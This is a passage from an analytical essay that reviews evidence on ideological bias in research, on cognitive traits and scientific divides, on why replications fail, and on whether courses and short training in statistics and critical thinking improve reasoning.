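Breznau told the news site PsyPost that he first thought Borjas had found a fluke (Dolan, *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results*, 2026). The two then reanalysed the data together without adjusting for the teams' methods. They counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws. Of the remaining teams, they counted those with at least one member who wanted much tougher laws as anti-immigration, and the rest as moderate. This gave 31 pro-immigration, 9 anti-immigration and 31 moderate teams.

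The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The averages are in the order that Borjas expected, but they are close together. The gap between the two extreme groups grows once the analysis takes account of the teams' academic disciplines, as the figures in the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* show:

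| Comparison | Pro-immigration minus anti-immigration | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all estimates | 0.033 | not given |
| Every team counts equally | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Also allowing for the lead researcher's discipline | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Allowing instead for the mix of disciplines in the team | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Main analysis, which adds skills, experience and team size | 0.085 | 0.031 |

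The standard error measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance, and a result usually needs to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. By that standard, the gap is significant only when the analysis accounts for discipline.

Borjas and Breznau attribute about two-thirds of the gap to five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Borjas and Breznau picked the five choices from 103 recorded decisions after the results were available. They also calculated the estimate for each combination by averaging the estimates of the teams that used it. If only one team used a combination, the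 average is that team's own result, so it can't show that the method was responsible.

Other participants also anonymously rated each team's planned analysis after seeing a description of the method but not the results. Moderate teams received the best ratings on average and pro-immigration teams the worst. Strong views may lead to worse methods, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the reviewers may also have preferred conventional analyses.

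### How strong is the evidence of political bias?

Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory because the original study was not designed to test for ideological bias. The study could not assign researchers their political views, so some other difference between the teams could explain the results. The nine anti-immigration teams supplied only 134 of the 1,253 estimates. Sixteen of those 134 were strongly negative and statistically significant, compared with 16 of the 575 from pro-immigration teams. One or two anti-immigration teams could have produced most of their 16, so the apparent difference may not hold for anti-immigration teams in general. Some researchers may also have hidden their opposition to immigration because the organisers would see their answers.

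Because there were so few anti-immigration teams, Borjas and Breznau also compared the 31 pro-immigration teams with the other 40. The difference was 0.04 and significant, but again only after they controlled for discipline. They ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of 10%. But the versions all use the same 71 teams, so a quirk in a few teams could affect most of the results.

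Two German sociologists, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), think this is what happened. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, they reproduced the published numbers but found that the main result depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded the teams' disciplines. The analysis controlled for discipline by comparing teams only with others in the same category. Some categories contained only one team, so those teams did not affect the result. Auspurg and Brüderl say that this effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the claim about ideology. When they put these teams back, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they prepared and weighted the estimates as Breznau had in the first report.

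Their comment also questions why discipline should matter so much, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Controlling for a variable can reveal a real effect that the raw averages hide. For example, if disciplines with many pro-immigration researchers also favoured methods that give low estimates, the two influences would partly cancel out in the raw averages. But such patterns are rare, and one that nobody had good reason to expect often means that the statistical model is wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models, and the effect was significant in only the published one and two close variants.

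Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), saying that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found fault with all of them, so those two may be biased themselves. That may be true, but people usually choose to check papers they already doubt, and a critic's record doesn't show whether four teams were missing from a calculation. Borjas and Breznau also found a gap when they used a much simpler method, coding teams by only the lead researcher's discipline, and this is a better argument in their favour.

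The statistician Andrew Gelman commented on the exchange in *The new rule in economics*. He noticed that the original paper marks results with a star if they pass a threshold of 10%, and that a table in the reply loosens this to 20%. Economists often use 10%, but Gelman had never seen 20% used. He thinks the data are noisy and that Borjas and Breznau should say so openly, but he doesn't consider a result worthless because it misses a threshold.

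The evidence that politics influenced these estimates is therefore weak. If four of the 71 teams can change the result, the study is too small to support a confident answer, whoever is right about the coding. The dispute is also itself a small many-analysts study, since two pairs of experienced researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same data, each with dozens or hundreds of models to support its case.

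Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, the effect they found would come from researchers' wishes rather than their beliefs, so it isn't quite confirmation bias. More than half of the researchers had expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes, but these expectations did not predict their estimates and were almost uncorrelated with their views on immigration (r = −0.08). It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would wish for. A reader's comment below the blog post mentions libertarians who favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for the welfare state.

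Nobody recorded which analyses the teams tried and abandoned, so the study can't show how any bias would have operated. Researchers may have searched for a result they liked. They may also have tried analyses in good faith until an answer seemed reasonable, and would have kept going longer if the first answer was unwelcome.

### Temperament and schools of thought

Researchers who disagree may also differ in how they like to think. For *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and related fields. The researchers marked their positions on 16 disputed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions included whether personality is stable throughout life and whether things like short-term memory really exist or are only useful concepts. The researchers also filled in questionnaires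 about their own cognitive traits, such as how well they tolerate ambiguity and how vividly they picture objects.

Every question had researchers at both extremes, and researchers' positions were related to their traits. Those who tolerated ambiguity well were less likely to see human behaviour as rational self-interest (r = −0.18) or to think that short-term memory really exists (r = −0.15), and more likely to prefer explanations that combine several mental processes (r = 0.12). Those who thought more in words were slightly more likely to believe that human thought depends on language.

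These correlations are small. Even in the largest, the trait and the position share only about 3% of their variation. To test whether the correlations arise because people with certain traits choose certain specialities and learn the views common there, Sulik and colleagues compared pairs of researchers, allowing for how similar their areas, topics and methods were. Pairs with similar traits still tended to hold similar positions, though this link was about half as strong as the one between positions and research methods. Pairs with similar traits also tended to cite similar literature, but working in the same area was far more strongly linked to citing similar literature.

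Only about 3% of the people invited took part, and they had published more than those who didn't. Participants also described their own traits, and years of work in a field may change how people see themselves. For example, a neuroscientist may have come to dislike ambiguity after years of looking for clear mechanisms, rather than choosing neuroscience because she already disliked it.

The survey doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because these questions have no agreed answers. Sulik and colleagues explicitly avoid linking any trait to worse science. But if temperament makes some theories more appealing, more data may not settle some disputes, and a course in statistics probably won't either. A field could still benefit if people of different temperaments work on the same question.

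### Why replications fail

Many people take failed replications as proof that scientists deceive themselves. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the largest recent set of replication results in these fields, covering 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies found a significant effect in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% if every paper counts equally. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical shared variation fell from about 6% to 1%.

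These figures show that readers should not take a single published finding on trust, but they are weak evidence of how the researchers were thinking. The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses shows why. If 100 are true, studies detect 80 of those and also produce 45 false positives. Suppose journals publish only these 125 significant results, and someone repeats all of them in larger studies that detect 90% of true effects. About 72 of the true findings will succeed again, along with 1 of the false ones by luck, for a total of 73 out of 125, or 58%.

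Everyone in this example reasoned perfectly, yet 42% of the replications failed. If 300 of the hypotheses had been true instead of 100, 21% would have failed. A field that tests many unlikely hypotheses will therefore have more failed replications than a field that tests likelier ones, even if its scientists are equally careful.

Selective publication can also explain why effects shrink. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10 and many researchers study it with 100 people each. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If journals accept only significant results, every positive correlation they publish will be at least about twice the true one, even though no researcher has done anything wrong. A larger replication will then find a correlation close to 0.10. A researcher who uses the published correlation to choose the replication's sample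 size will recruit too few people, and the replication may fail even though the effect is real.

Incentives are another cause. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* argues that researchers can benefit greatly from trying many analyses on a small dataset and reporting the surprising one. Journals are likely to accept the result, and other researchers are unlikely to reproduce it. A scientist who does this knowingly may know exactly how weak the evidence is. In Stanovich's terms, the scientist's beliefs would then be rational, and so would the action if the goal is a permanent job. Training in how to weigh evidence would not change this behavior.

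A replication can also fail because the new participants differ from the original ones, or because the new team analyses its data differently. The immigration study shows how much the analysis can matter, since its teams reached different conclusions from the same data.

Biased thinking probably also contributes to failed replications. Researchers who want an effect to be real may stop looking for errors too soon, or persuade themselves that they had always meant to run the analysis that worked. But the finished paper would look the same if they had done this deliberately or had been lucky. To measure how much bias contributes, researchers have to hold incentives and sample sizes constant and vary only what the scientist knows or hopes for, as Mahoney did with his reviewers. Comparisons of blinded and unblinded studies come close to doing this for research itself.

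## Studies of students before and after long courses

Scientists take courses for years before they run their own studies. If some of those courses improve reasoning, their teaching methods could be a model for further training. Psychologists have looked for improvement by giving students reasoning problems at the start and end of a course or degree. These studies cover months or years of teaching, and few training experiments last that long.

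### Latin, Greek and the trained mind

Formal discipline is the idea that studying a difficult formal subject strengthens reasoning in general. The psychologist Richard Nisbett, in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, traces it to Plato, who wanted future leaders to learn arithmetic because he thought it made even slow pupils quicker. Medieval scholars added logic to the curriculum, and Renaissance humanists added Latin and Greek. One English teacher Nisbett quotes thought the great merit of Latin was its difficulty.

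The American psychologist Edward Thorndike doubted all this and tested it with his colleague Robert Woodworth. In *The influence of improvement in one mental function* (1901), they had six people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. The six became much more accurate, but they improved less at estimating the areas of other shapes, and some did not improve at all. Thorndike and Woodworth also had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, and again found little benefit for similar tasks.

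Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only if the two have elements in common. For example, someone who learns that they usually underestimate areas can correct for this with any shape. On this view, Latin might help a student learn Italian but not judge an argument. According to Time's *Big Chief's GG*, Thorndike's findings sped up the removal of Latin and Greek from school curricula.

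The experiments were a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion, because no participant learned a rule that applies to other problems. Inglis and Simpson write in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study* that mathematicians and curriculum bodies also still widely accept the older idea. They had previously found that mathematics students reasoned differently from arts students about "if … then" statements, but the two groups may also have differed in general intelligence.

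### Rules that people half know

Nisbett agreed that Latin was a poor way to teach reasoning, but he thought psychologists had given up too soon on teaching general rules. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues argued that people already have rough, intuitive versions of some statistical principles. People are more likely to use these principles when chance obviously plays a part, as in a lottery, or when their culture expects it. A teacher could therefore refine a rule that students already partly know and show them where else it applies.

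One of these rules is the law of large numbers, which says that larger random samples tend to be closer to the population they come from. If a proportion p of a population has some feature, the proportion in a random sample of n will typically miss p by about

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 70% of the sweets in a large jar are blue, the share of blue sweets in a sample of 4 is typically off by 23 percentage points, and in a sample of 25 by 9 percentage points. Most people would trust the larger sample more, though hardly anyone knows the formula for these errors.

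Nisbett calls these rules pragmatic because they concern situations that people often meet, such as causes, samples and permissions. He thinks the rules of formal logic are harder to teach because many are so artificial that people have no rough version of them to build on. In an experiment by Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, Wason's four-card problem was easier when its rule was about permission. About 20% of people solved the original problem, but about 60% solved a version with the rule "If one is to take action 'A,' then one must first satisfy precondition 'P.'" This version was just as abstract, but people know how permission works.

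Cheng and her colleagues also found that a whole course in logic did not help students with "if … then" problems, while a brief lesson on obligations did. Nisbett reports that logic courses also failed to help undergraduates in a study that he and Darrin Lehman published in 1990. Two years of graduate study in philosophy did not help with these problems either, although it made students better at finding damaging counterarguments.

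### From gumballs to baseball

*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) tested whether teaching people the law of large numbers would change how they reason about ordinary events. In the first experiment, 347 adults and high school students from New Jersey answered open-ended questions. In one, a student is choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first like it and his friends at the second don't, but he visits each for a day and likes only the second. A statistical answer would be that one day is a small sample of life at a college.

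Some participants first read an explanation of the law and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and a third group did both. The training took at most about 25 minutes. People without training used statistical ideas in 42% of their answers, compared with 56% after the explanation, 54% after the examples and 64% after both. A one-sentence reminder of the law made almost no difference, so the trained groups had probably learned more than just what the experimenters wanted to hear.

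In a second experiment, some students saw only examples about chance devices such as slot machines, and others saw only examples about personal judgements. Each kind of training helped about as much with other kinds of problem as with the kind it covered, which Thorndike would not have predicted. However, people took the test straight after the lesson, when the rule was still fresh in their minds. The training also had a small drawback. On three of seven questions where a small sample was not the problem, about 16% of trained people still criticised the sample size, compared with 10% of the others.

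Fong and colleagues tested students outside class. They randomly chose 193 men from a university statistics course with more than 600 students, and telephoned half in the first week of the semester and the rest in the last. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sports and began with real opinion questions. She then asked why the winner of baseball's Rookie of the Year award, given to the best new player, usually does worse in his second season. In the first week, 16% of students gave a statistical answer, such as that the winner had had an exceptionally good year, compared with 37% in the last week.

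Another question was why some batter always has an average of about .450 (a hit in 45% of attempts) after two weeks, though nobody has kept that up for a season. A batter with a true average of .300 and 50 attempts in two weeks will typically be about .065 above or below .300, and has about a 1% chance of reaching .450. With a few hundred batters in the league, one or two will probably do it by luck. Over 500 attempts, the typical difference shrinks to about .020, and reaching .450 is almost impossible. The share of answers that were statistical rose from 50% to 70%.

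None of the students suspected a connection with their course, so this is good evidence that statistics lessons can affect thinking outside the classroom. But the course made no difference to answers to two other questions in the same survey, one about tie-breakers in squash and one about whether marriage harms athletes' performance. There was no comparison group taking a different course, so other experiences during the semester may have contributed. After a semester of statistics, 63% of the students still did not mention chance when explaining a standard example of regression toward the mean.

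People with more education tend to give better answers. Fong and colleagues asked people why a traveller who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she returns. Among college students who had never taken statistics, 5% gave a statistical explanation, compared with about 80% of scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates. The scientists probably differed from the students in ability and experience as well as in statistical training. Drawing on such research, *Teaching reasoning* (Nisbett, Fong and colleagues, 1987) was much more optimistic about whether reasoning can be taught than psychologists had been for most of the century.

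### Graduate students in four fields

Students improve for many reasons besides their courses. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) quotes a 1987 review by McMillan, which concluded that seniors probably think more critically than freshmen but that most studies couldn't separate the effect of college from that of growing up. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), addressed this by comparing graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. If students improve only because they get older, all four groups should improve about equally, but if they learn the rules their own field teaches, each group should improve at different things.

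Lehman and colleagues expected psychology and medical students to learn about samples and misleading comparisons, because psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from people who vary a great deal. They expected chemistry students to learn less about these, since in their first years they mostly study causes that always produce the same effect. Law students deal with permissions and obligations, which should help them with "if … then" problems.

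The test took 40 to 60 minutes and had four kinds of question. The statistical questions included the .450 batting average and the choice between colleges. The methodological questions were about confounding, where something other than the supposed cause could explain a result. In one, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and students must choose the fact that most weakens the claim. The right answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar nearby cities. The conditional questions resembled Wason's cards. In one, an official at Manila airport must decide which health forms to turn over to check that everyone entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera. The fourth kind tested verbal reasoning, which Lehman and colleagues expected to improve slightly in every field.

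Lehman and colleagues ran two comparisons at Michigan. The cross-sectional one compared 396 first-year students with 157 others who had started at least two years earlier. The longitudinal one retested 206 of the first-year students at the start of their third year, using a different version of the test. Each design avoids a weakness of the other. A cross-sectional comparison can mislead if weaker students have dropped out by the third year, and a longitudinal one can mislead if students improve merely because they have taken the test before. To check for this practice effect, the researchers gave the test twice, six weeks apart, to 129 other medical students, whose reasoning scores did not rise.

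Verbal reasoning improved a little in all four fields, by between 4% and 17%. The statistical and methodological scores, which Lehman and colleagues combined, changed very differently from field to field. Their test statistics can be converted to effect sizes. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ people,

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where t is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. For psychology, with 25 first-year and 33 third-year students, that is 5.00 × √(1/25 + 1/33), or 1.33. For students tested twice, the comparable figure is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains.

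| Field | Third-year compared with first-year students | Same students after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Medicine | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Law | below 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry | below 0.27 | below 0.24 |

Only the gains in psychology and medicine were statistically significant. Age alone can't explain them, because law students also got older. Prior differences between the fields can't easily explain them either, since the students who took the test twice started with similar statistical and methodological scores in all four fields. But people who choose psychology may be more interested in statistical and methodological problems, and might have improved more than law students even without the teaching.

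Students can improve at using a rule and still be far from mastering it. Lehman and colleagues note that Michigan's medical students learned about false positives, yet most of the medical staff and students tested in Boston got the rare-disease problem wrong. The Michigan test was also mostly multiple choice, so students only had to recognise the right explanation.

The results for conditional problems were weaker. Students of law, medicine and psychology improved significantly in the longitudinal comparison but not in the cross-sectional one. Chemistry students did not improve in either, but the differences between the fields were not statistically significant.

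### Did chemistry really teach nothing?

Chemistry students did not improve significantly on any part of the test, but with 31 first-year and 26 later students, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in medicine. Only 18 of the 31 first-year students were still enrolled two years later. Those who left had lower admissions scores on average, which should have made the later group look better than the first-year students, so the lack of a difference is harder to dismiss.

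Lehman and colleagues repeated the cross-sectional study with psychology and chemistry students at the University of California, Los Angeles. On statistical and methodological questions, first-year chemistry students got 29.0% right and third-year students 33.8%, but the difference was not significant. The psychology students improved less than those at Michigan, so Lehman and colleagues looked at the branches of psychology separately. In social, clinical, developmental and personality psychology, first-year students scored 40.5% and third-year students 64.2%. In branches closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, first-year students scored 47.4% and third-year students 36.1%.

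Lehman and colleagues suggest that students in the natural-science branches learn the same statistical rules but get less practice applying them to everyday events. If so, a statistics course may do little without practice on messy problems. But the evidence is weak, because the natural-science groups had only eight and nine students, and the researchers split the sample after noticing that the overall effect was smaller than at Michigan. The psychology students as a whole scored about 43% in the first year and 54% in the third.

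### A general rule or a list of known flaws

*Is Formal Training Really Formal?* (Thompson, Rosenblum and Koslowski, 1998) offered another explanation for the gains. Lehman and colleagues thought that psychology students had learned a general principle, to rule out alternative explanations. But psychology courses also teach students about particular flaws that are common in social research, such as studying only volunteers. Students who have learned these flaws will do well on a test that contains them, even if they can't find unfamiliar ones.

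Thompson and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge by teaching some first-year college students about one common flaw and others only the general rule. All the students then criticised summaries of social science studies. In preliminary results, students who knew about a particular flaw were more likely to consider it. Those who had learned the general rule looked for other explanations, but they were less accurate and often thought of explanations that weren't relevant. The published account is one page long and gives no figures, so its support for the objection is not conclusive.

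The Michigan test included everyday problems, such as the one about the police chief, as well as problems about published research. At UCLA, the two kinds of psychologist also differed more on everyday problems than on scientific ones. But an everyday problem can contain a textbook flaw. Social scientists learn to make comparisons, such as checking whether crime also fell in similar cities, when they evaluate any new policy.

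The objection also suggests a kinder explanation of the chemistry results. Chemists may have learned to suspect contaminated samples or badly calibrated instruments, which the test did not cover. A fairer test would give chemists and psychologists questions about flaws in both fields' experiments.

Research on economic reasoning also suggests that people learn the rules of their own field. Nisbett describes a study of Michigan professors in which economists were much more likely than biologists or humanities professors to ignore money already spent and to compare a plan with its alternatives. The biologists were not much better at this than their students, although biologists make such decisions whenever they choose which projects to continue. A single undergraduate economics course made no difference.

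If Thompson and colleagues are right, researchers would benefit more from studying the flaws that have misled people in their own field than from taking a general course on critical thinking. The general rule could still help them find a flaw that nobody has listed yet, but they would also need to know the subject.

### Two critical thinking classes

A general course might do better if it gave students enough practice in recognising when a rule applies. The American Federation of Teachers' *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* describes a classic experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that also damage healthy tissue. Some had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, which contained the solution in another form. They still couldn't solve the problem, because they didn't notice that the story was relevant. After a hint that it might help,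 nearly everyone solved it.

Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (2026), studied a university course that concentrates on this difficulty. It lasts one semester and teaches five rules, among other things:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next.
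- Consider opportunity costs, which are what you give up by not choosing the best alternative.
- Don't expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out.

In the commitment phase, the teacher introduces each rule with a case so easy that students state the rule themselves. In the case for opportunity costs, someone who may keep one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Students agree that this is foolish and commit to the rule. They also learn rhymes, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses" for regression to the mean.

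The recognition phase lasts for the rest of the semester. Students get harder cases in mixed order and have to work out which of several rules applies to each. They may judge whether the death penalty deters crime and whether an exercise programme works, two questions with the same causal structure. A student who argues from political conviction or personal experience gets a reminder of the easy case, and then has to explain why they aren't following a rule they accepted in public.

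Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two of these classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. At the start and end of the semester, all the students read short statements of fact and rated how much reason each gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one example, Moldova passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the conclusion is that the law reduced crime. Each conclusion broke one of the rules, so lower ratings were better. In this table, d measures how much the changes in the two groups differed.

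| Error | Critical thinking classes | Other classes | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 4.34 to 2.73 | 4.54 to 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Ignoring regression | 4.52 to 2.04 | 4.74 to 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Counting sunk costs | 5.37 to 1.41 | 5.53 to 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Ignoring opportunity costs | 5.38 to 2.24 | 5.38 to 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 to 2.15 | 2.30 to 2.66 | 0.18 |

The course clearly reduced the first four errors on this test, and these effects are very large compared with those of most other training. For example, Bishop and colleagues estimated that the statistics course had an effect of less than 0.5 on Fong's two baseball questions. The gambler's fallacy question was probably too easy, since most students already rejected the conclusion before the course.

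The students were not randomly assigned to classes, but the two groups began with similar scores and the students in other classes hardly changed, so neither prior ability nor a semester of growing up explains the gap. Students who chose critical thinking may have been more eager to learn it, which could have made the effect somewhat larger. An earlier study by Bishop and colleagues, with 147 trained students and 248 others, also found gains on the same four rules. They did not preregister the study reported here.

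The test is a bigger weakness. It had only one question for each error and was co-written by someone who taught the course. The largest effect was on a question about a traveller's nonrefundable $500 deposit, with the conclusion that the deposit "weighs in favor of" going to the beach. The course had used almost the same sentence as an example of a mistake, so students could have answered correctly from memory. Judging a traveller in a story is also much easier than abandoning your own project after two years of work.

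### Sixteen months later

Sixteen months after the course ended, Bishop and colleagues invited everyone to take another test with new questions in the same format. In the sunk-cost question, a country had to decide whether to continue a war after four years of heavy losses. Only 94 students replied, 28 from the critical thinking classes and 66 from the others.

The reported effect sizes for these students (0.83 to 1.06 for the four rules) come from all three tests together, so they partly reflect the large differences at the end of the semester. The averages for each test show how much of the advantage remained at 16 months.

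| Error | Advantage at end of course (points) | Advantage after 16 months (points) | d at 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| Ignoring regression | 2.82 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Counting sunk costs | 3.84 | 2.31 | 1.32 |
| Ignoring opportunity costs | 3.06 | 2.63 | 1.52 |

The advantage shrank for every rule, most for regression, but much of it remained. Some of the decline may come from the new questions rather than from forgetting. The figures are imprecise because few people replied. With groups of this size, a d of 0.64 is compatible with a true effect from about 0.2 to 1.1.

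People who remembered the course well may have been more willing to reply. But about a quarter of each group replied, and the 28 trained students who did had scored much like their classmates at the end of the semester, except for somewhat better scores on the causal question. At the start of the course, the trained students who replied had a lower rating on the sunk-cost question than the others (4.79 compared with 5.59), so part of their later advantage on that question may not come from the course.

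### Better judgement or more doubt?

A course that trains students to find fault with arguments may simply make them doubt everything. On a test where nearly every conclusion is wrong, a student who gave every argument a low rating would look like an excellent reasoner. Bishop and colleagues therefore included two arguments that gave good reason to accept the conclusion. One repeated the argument about the Moldovan law and added that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. The other was about a contract that would lose $50,000 when a different contract would make a large profit.

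By the end of the course, the trained students' rating for the original Moldovan argument had fallen by 1.61 points. Their ratings had fallen by only 0.24 for the improved version and 0.22 for the good argument about the contract, and neither fall differed significantly from the change in the other classes. The students had mostly learned to tell the good arguments from the bad ones.

The results after 16 months are less clear. The trained students rated the two new good arguments 0.49 and 0.70 points lower than the other students did. Doubting all arguments by that much could account for half or more of their remaining advantage on regression (1.07 points), though not for most of their advantage on sunk costs or opportunity costs. The test included no good argument about regression for comparison, such as one about an improvement too large and lasting to be luck. Scientists need to recognise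 those cases too, because someone who attributes every change to chance will dismiss real effects.

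## Randomised trials of short training

Bishop's and Lehman's students had chosen what they studied, which may explain some of their progress. Random assignment evens out differences between groups, even in traits that experimenters can't measure, such as curiosity. The balance is only approximate. With 50 people in each group, the groups' average ability will typically differ by

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

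standard deviations through luck alone. A significance test allows for luck of this size, but it can't allow for students who signed up because they were keen.

A randomised trial supports only comparisons between the groups it assigns people to. If it assigns people to one of two courses, it can show which course works better but not whether either is better than nothing. The comparison becomes less reliable if many people leave before the last test, because the people who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other. People also usually know whether they have just had a lesson, so a trained group may score higher simply because it tries harder.

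The best-known trials took each participant between a few minutes and three hours. A working scientist could easily spare that, so short training is worth testing even if a semester-long course would achieve more.

### Statistical rules

Nisbett's gumball experiment tested people straight after a lesson on the law of large numbers. In 1991, he and Geoffrey Fong taught people the law with examples from one subject area, then tested them on problems from that area and another, either immediately or two weeks later. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) reports that people tested immediately did equally well in both areas. After two weeks, people did better in the familiar area and kept only part of their advantage in the other.

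Fong and Nisbett's participants seem to have remembered the law but noticed less often that it applied to unfamiliar problems. If they had forgotten it, they would have got worse equally in both areas. A psychologist who learned about small samples from surveys could likewise fail to notice that the lesson applies to a paper on mice.

Aczel and colleagues designed a training session to prevent this. They randomly divided 154 Hungarian university students into two training groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54. The training covered ten biases in a single session of about three hours, with 6 to 17 students in the room. For some of the biases, students worked through these steps:

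1. In twos and threes, they compared stories that looked different and tried to find the mistake the stories had in common.
2. The trainer explained the bias and the correct principle.
3. The students recalled an occasion when they had made the mistake, or imagined one when they might.
4. They suggested ways to avoid it, heard some that researchers recommend, and discussed how they would use them.

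For the other biases, students only listened to a presentation with the same examples and advice. One training group used the comparison method for six biases and heard the presentation on the other four, and the second group did the reverse. The comparison method relies on the idea that people who discover a principle themselves, from cases that share only that principle, will recognise it more easily in a new case.

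Four weeks later the gains were small. When Aczel and colleagues combined the questions on sample size, base rates, regression toward the mean and whether two things are related, students who had used the comparison method had improved more than untrained students. Students who had only heard the presentation fell between these two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Neither method produced a significant improvement on framing, anchoring, sunk costs, overconfidence or outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out.

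The test was too crude to rule out modest gains. It had one multiple-choice question for each bias, and with 50 people in each group, a simple comparison of right and wrong answers needs a gap of about 20 percentage points to reach significance. The one success isn't secure either. Aczel and colleagues report six main comparisons, and the successful one had a p-value of 0.02. If the training did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that good would be

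1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.11

Still, the result fits Stanovich's account. Before the training, only 16% of the students answered the sample-size question correctly, compared with 64% for anchoring. Many probably lacked the statistical rule, and a lesson can teach a missing rule more easily than it can stop people from being influenced by a number they have just seen.

### Biases taught by game and by video

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded some of the most ambitious training trials. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that compared computer games lasting about an hour with half-hour videos. Each game and video covered three biases.

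In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The player has to decide how to test hypotheses and judge why characters behaved as they did, all on limited evidence, and the program records how biased these decisions are. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases with examples. Players estimate how biased they have been and then see how biased they were. They also answer new practice questions and get immediate feedback. In the second game, players who kept giving biased answers got up to 16 extra practice questions.

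In the videos, a narrator defined the biases and actors demonstrated them. Viewers heard much the same advice as the players but got no practice or feedback.

Morewedge and colleagues recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh for the first experiment and 269 for the second. Most were students or had been to college. Participants took a test before the training, a different version straight afterwards and a third version online 8 or 12 weeks later. The results for the first three biases in this table come from the first experiment, which had the 8-week delay. The figures are effect sizes (d) for the reduction in bias.

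| Bias | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explaining behaviour by personality and ignoring circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
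| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These effects are large for an hour's training, and most were still sizeable two or three months later. But they come from comparing the same people before and after training. Participants were randomly assigned to the game or the video, and there was no untrained control group. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the first game worked better than its video, but much weaker evidence of how much either one helped.

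Some of the improvement may be a practice effect. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later trial by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. This group also gave less biased answers eight weeks later, though the games had a bigger effect.

The unit also makes the effects look bigger. For some of the confirmation-bias results, Morewedge and colleagues print the t statistic alongside d, and the two are related by d = t ÷ √(degrees of freedom). One example is 9.81 ÷ √159 = 0.78. As with Lehman's retested students, this divides the average improvement by the spread of the improvements, not by the spread of people's scores. If scores on the two tests correlate at r and are equally spread out, then

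usual d = reported d × √(2 × (1 − r))

Morewedge and colleagues give the game's overall effect after eight weeks as 1.11. With a correlation of 0.7, it would shrink to 0.86, which is still large.

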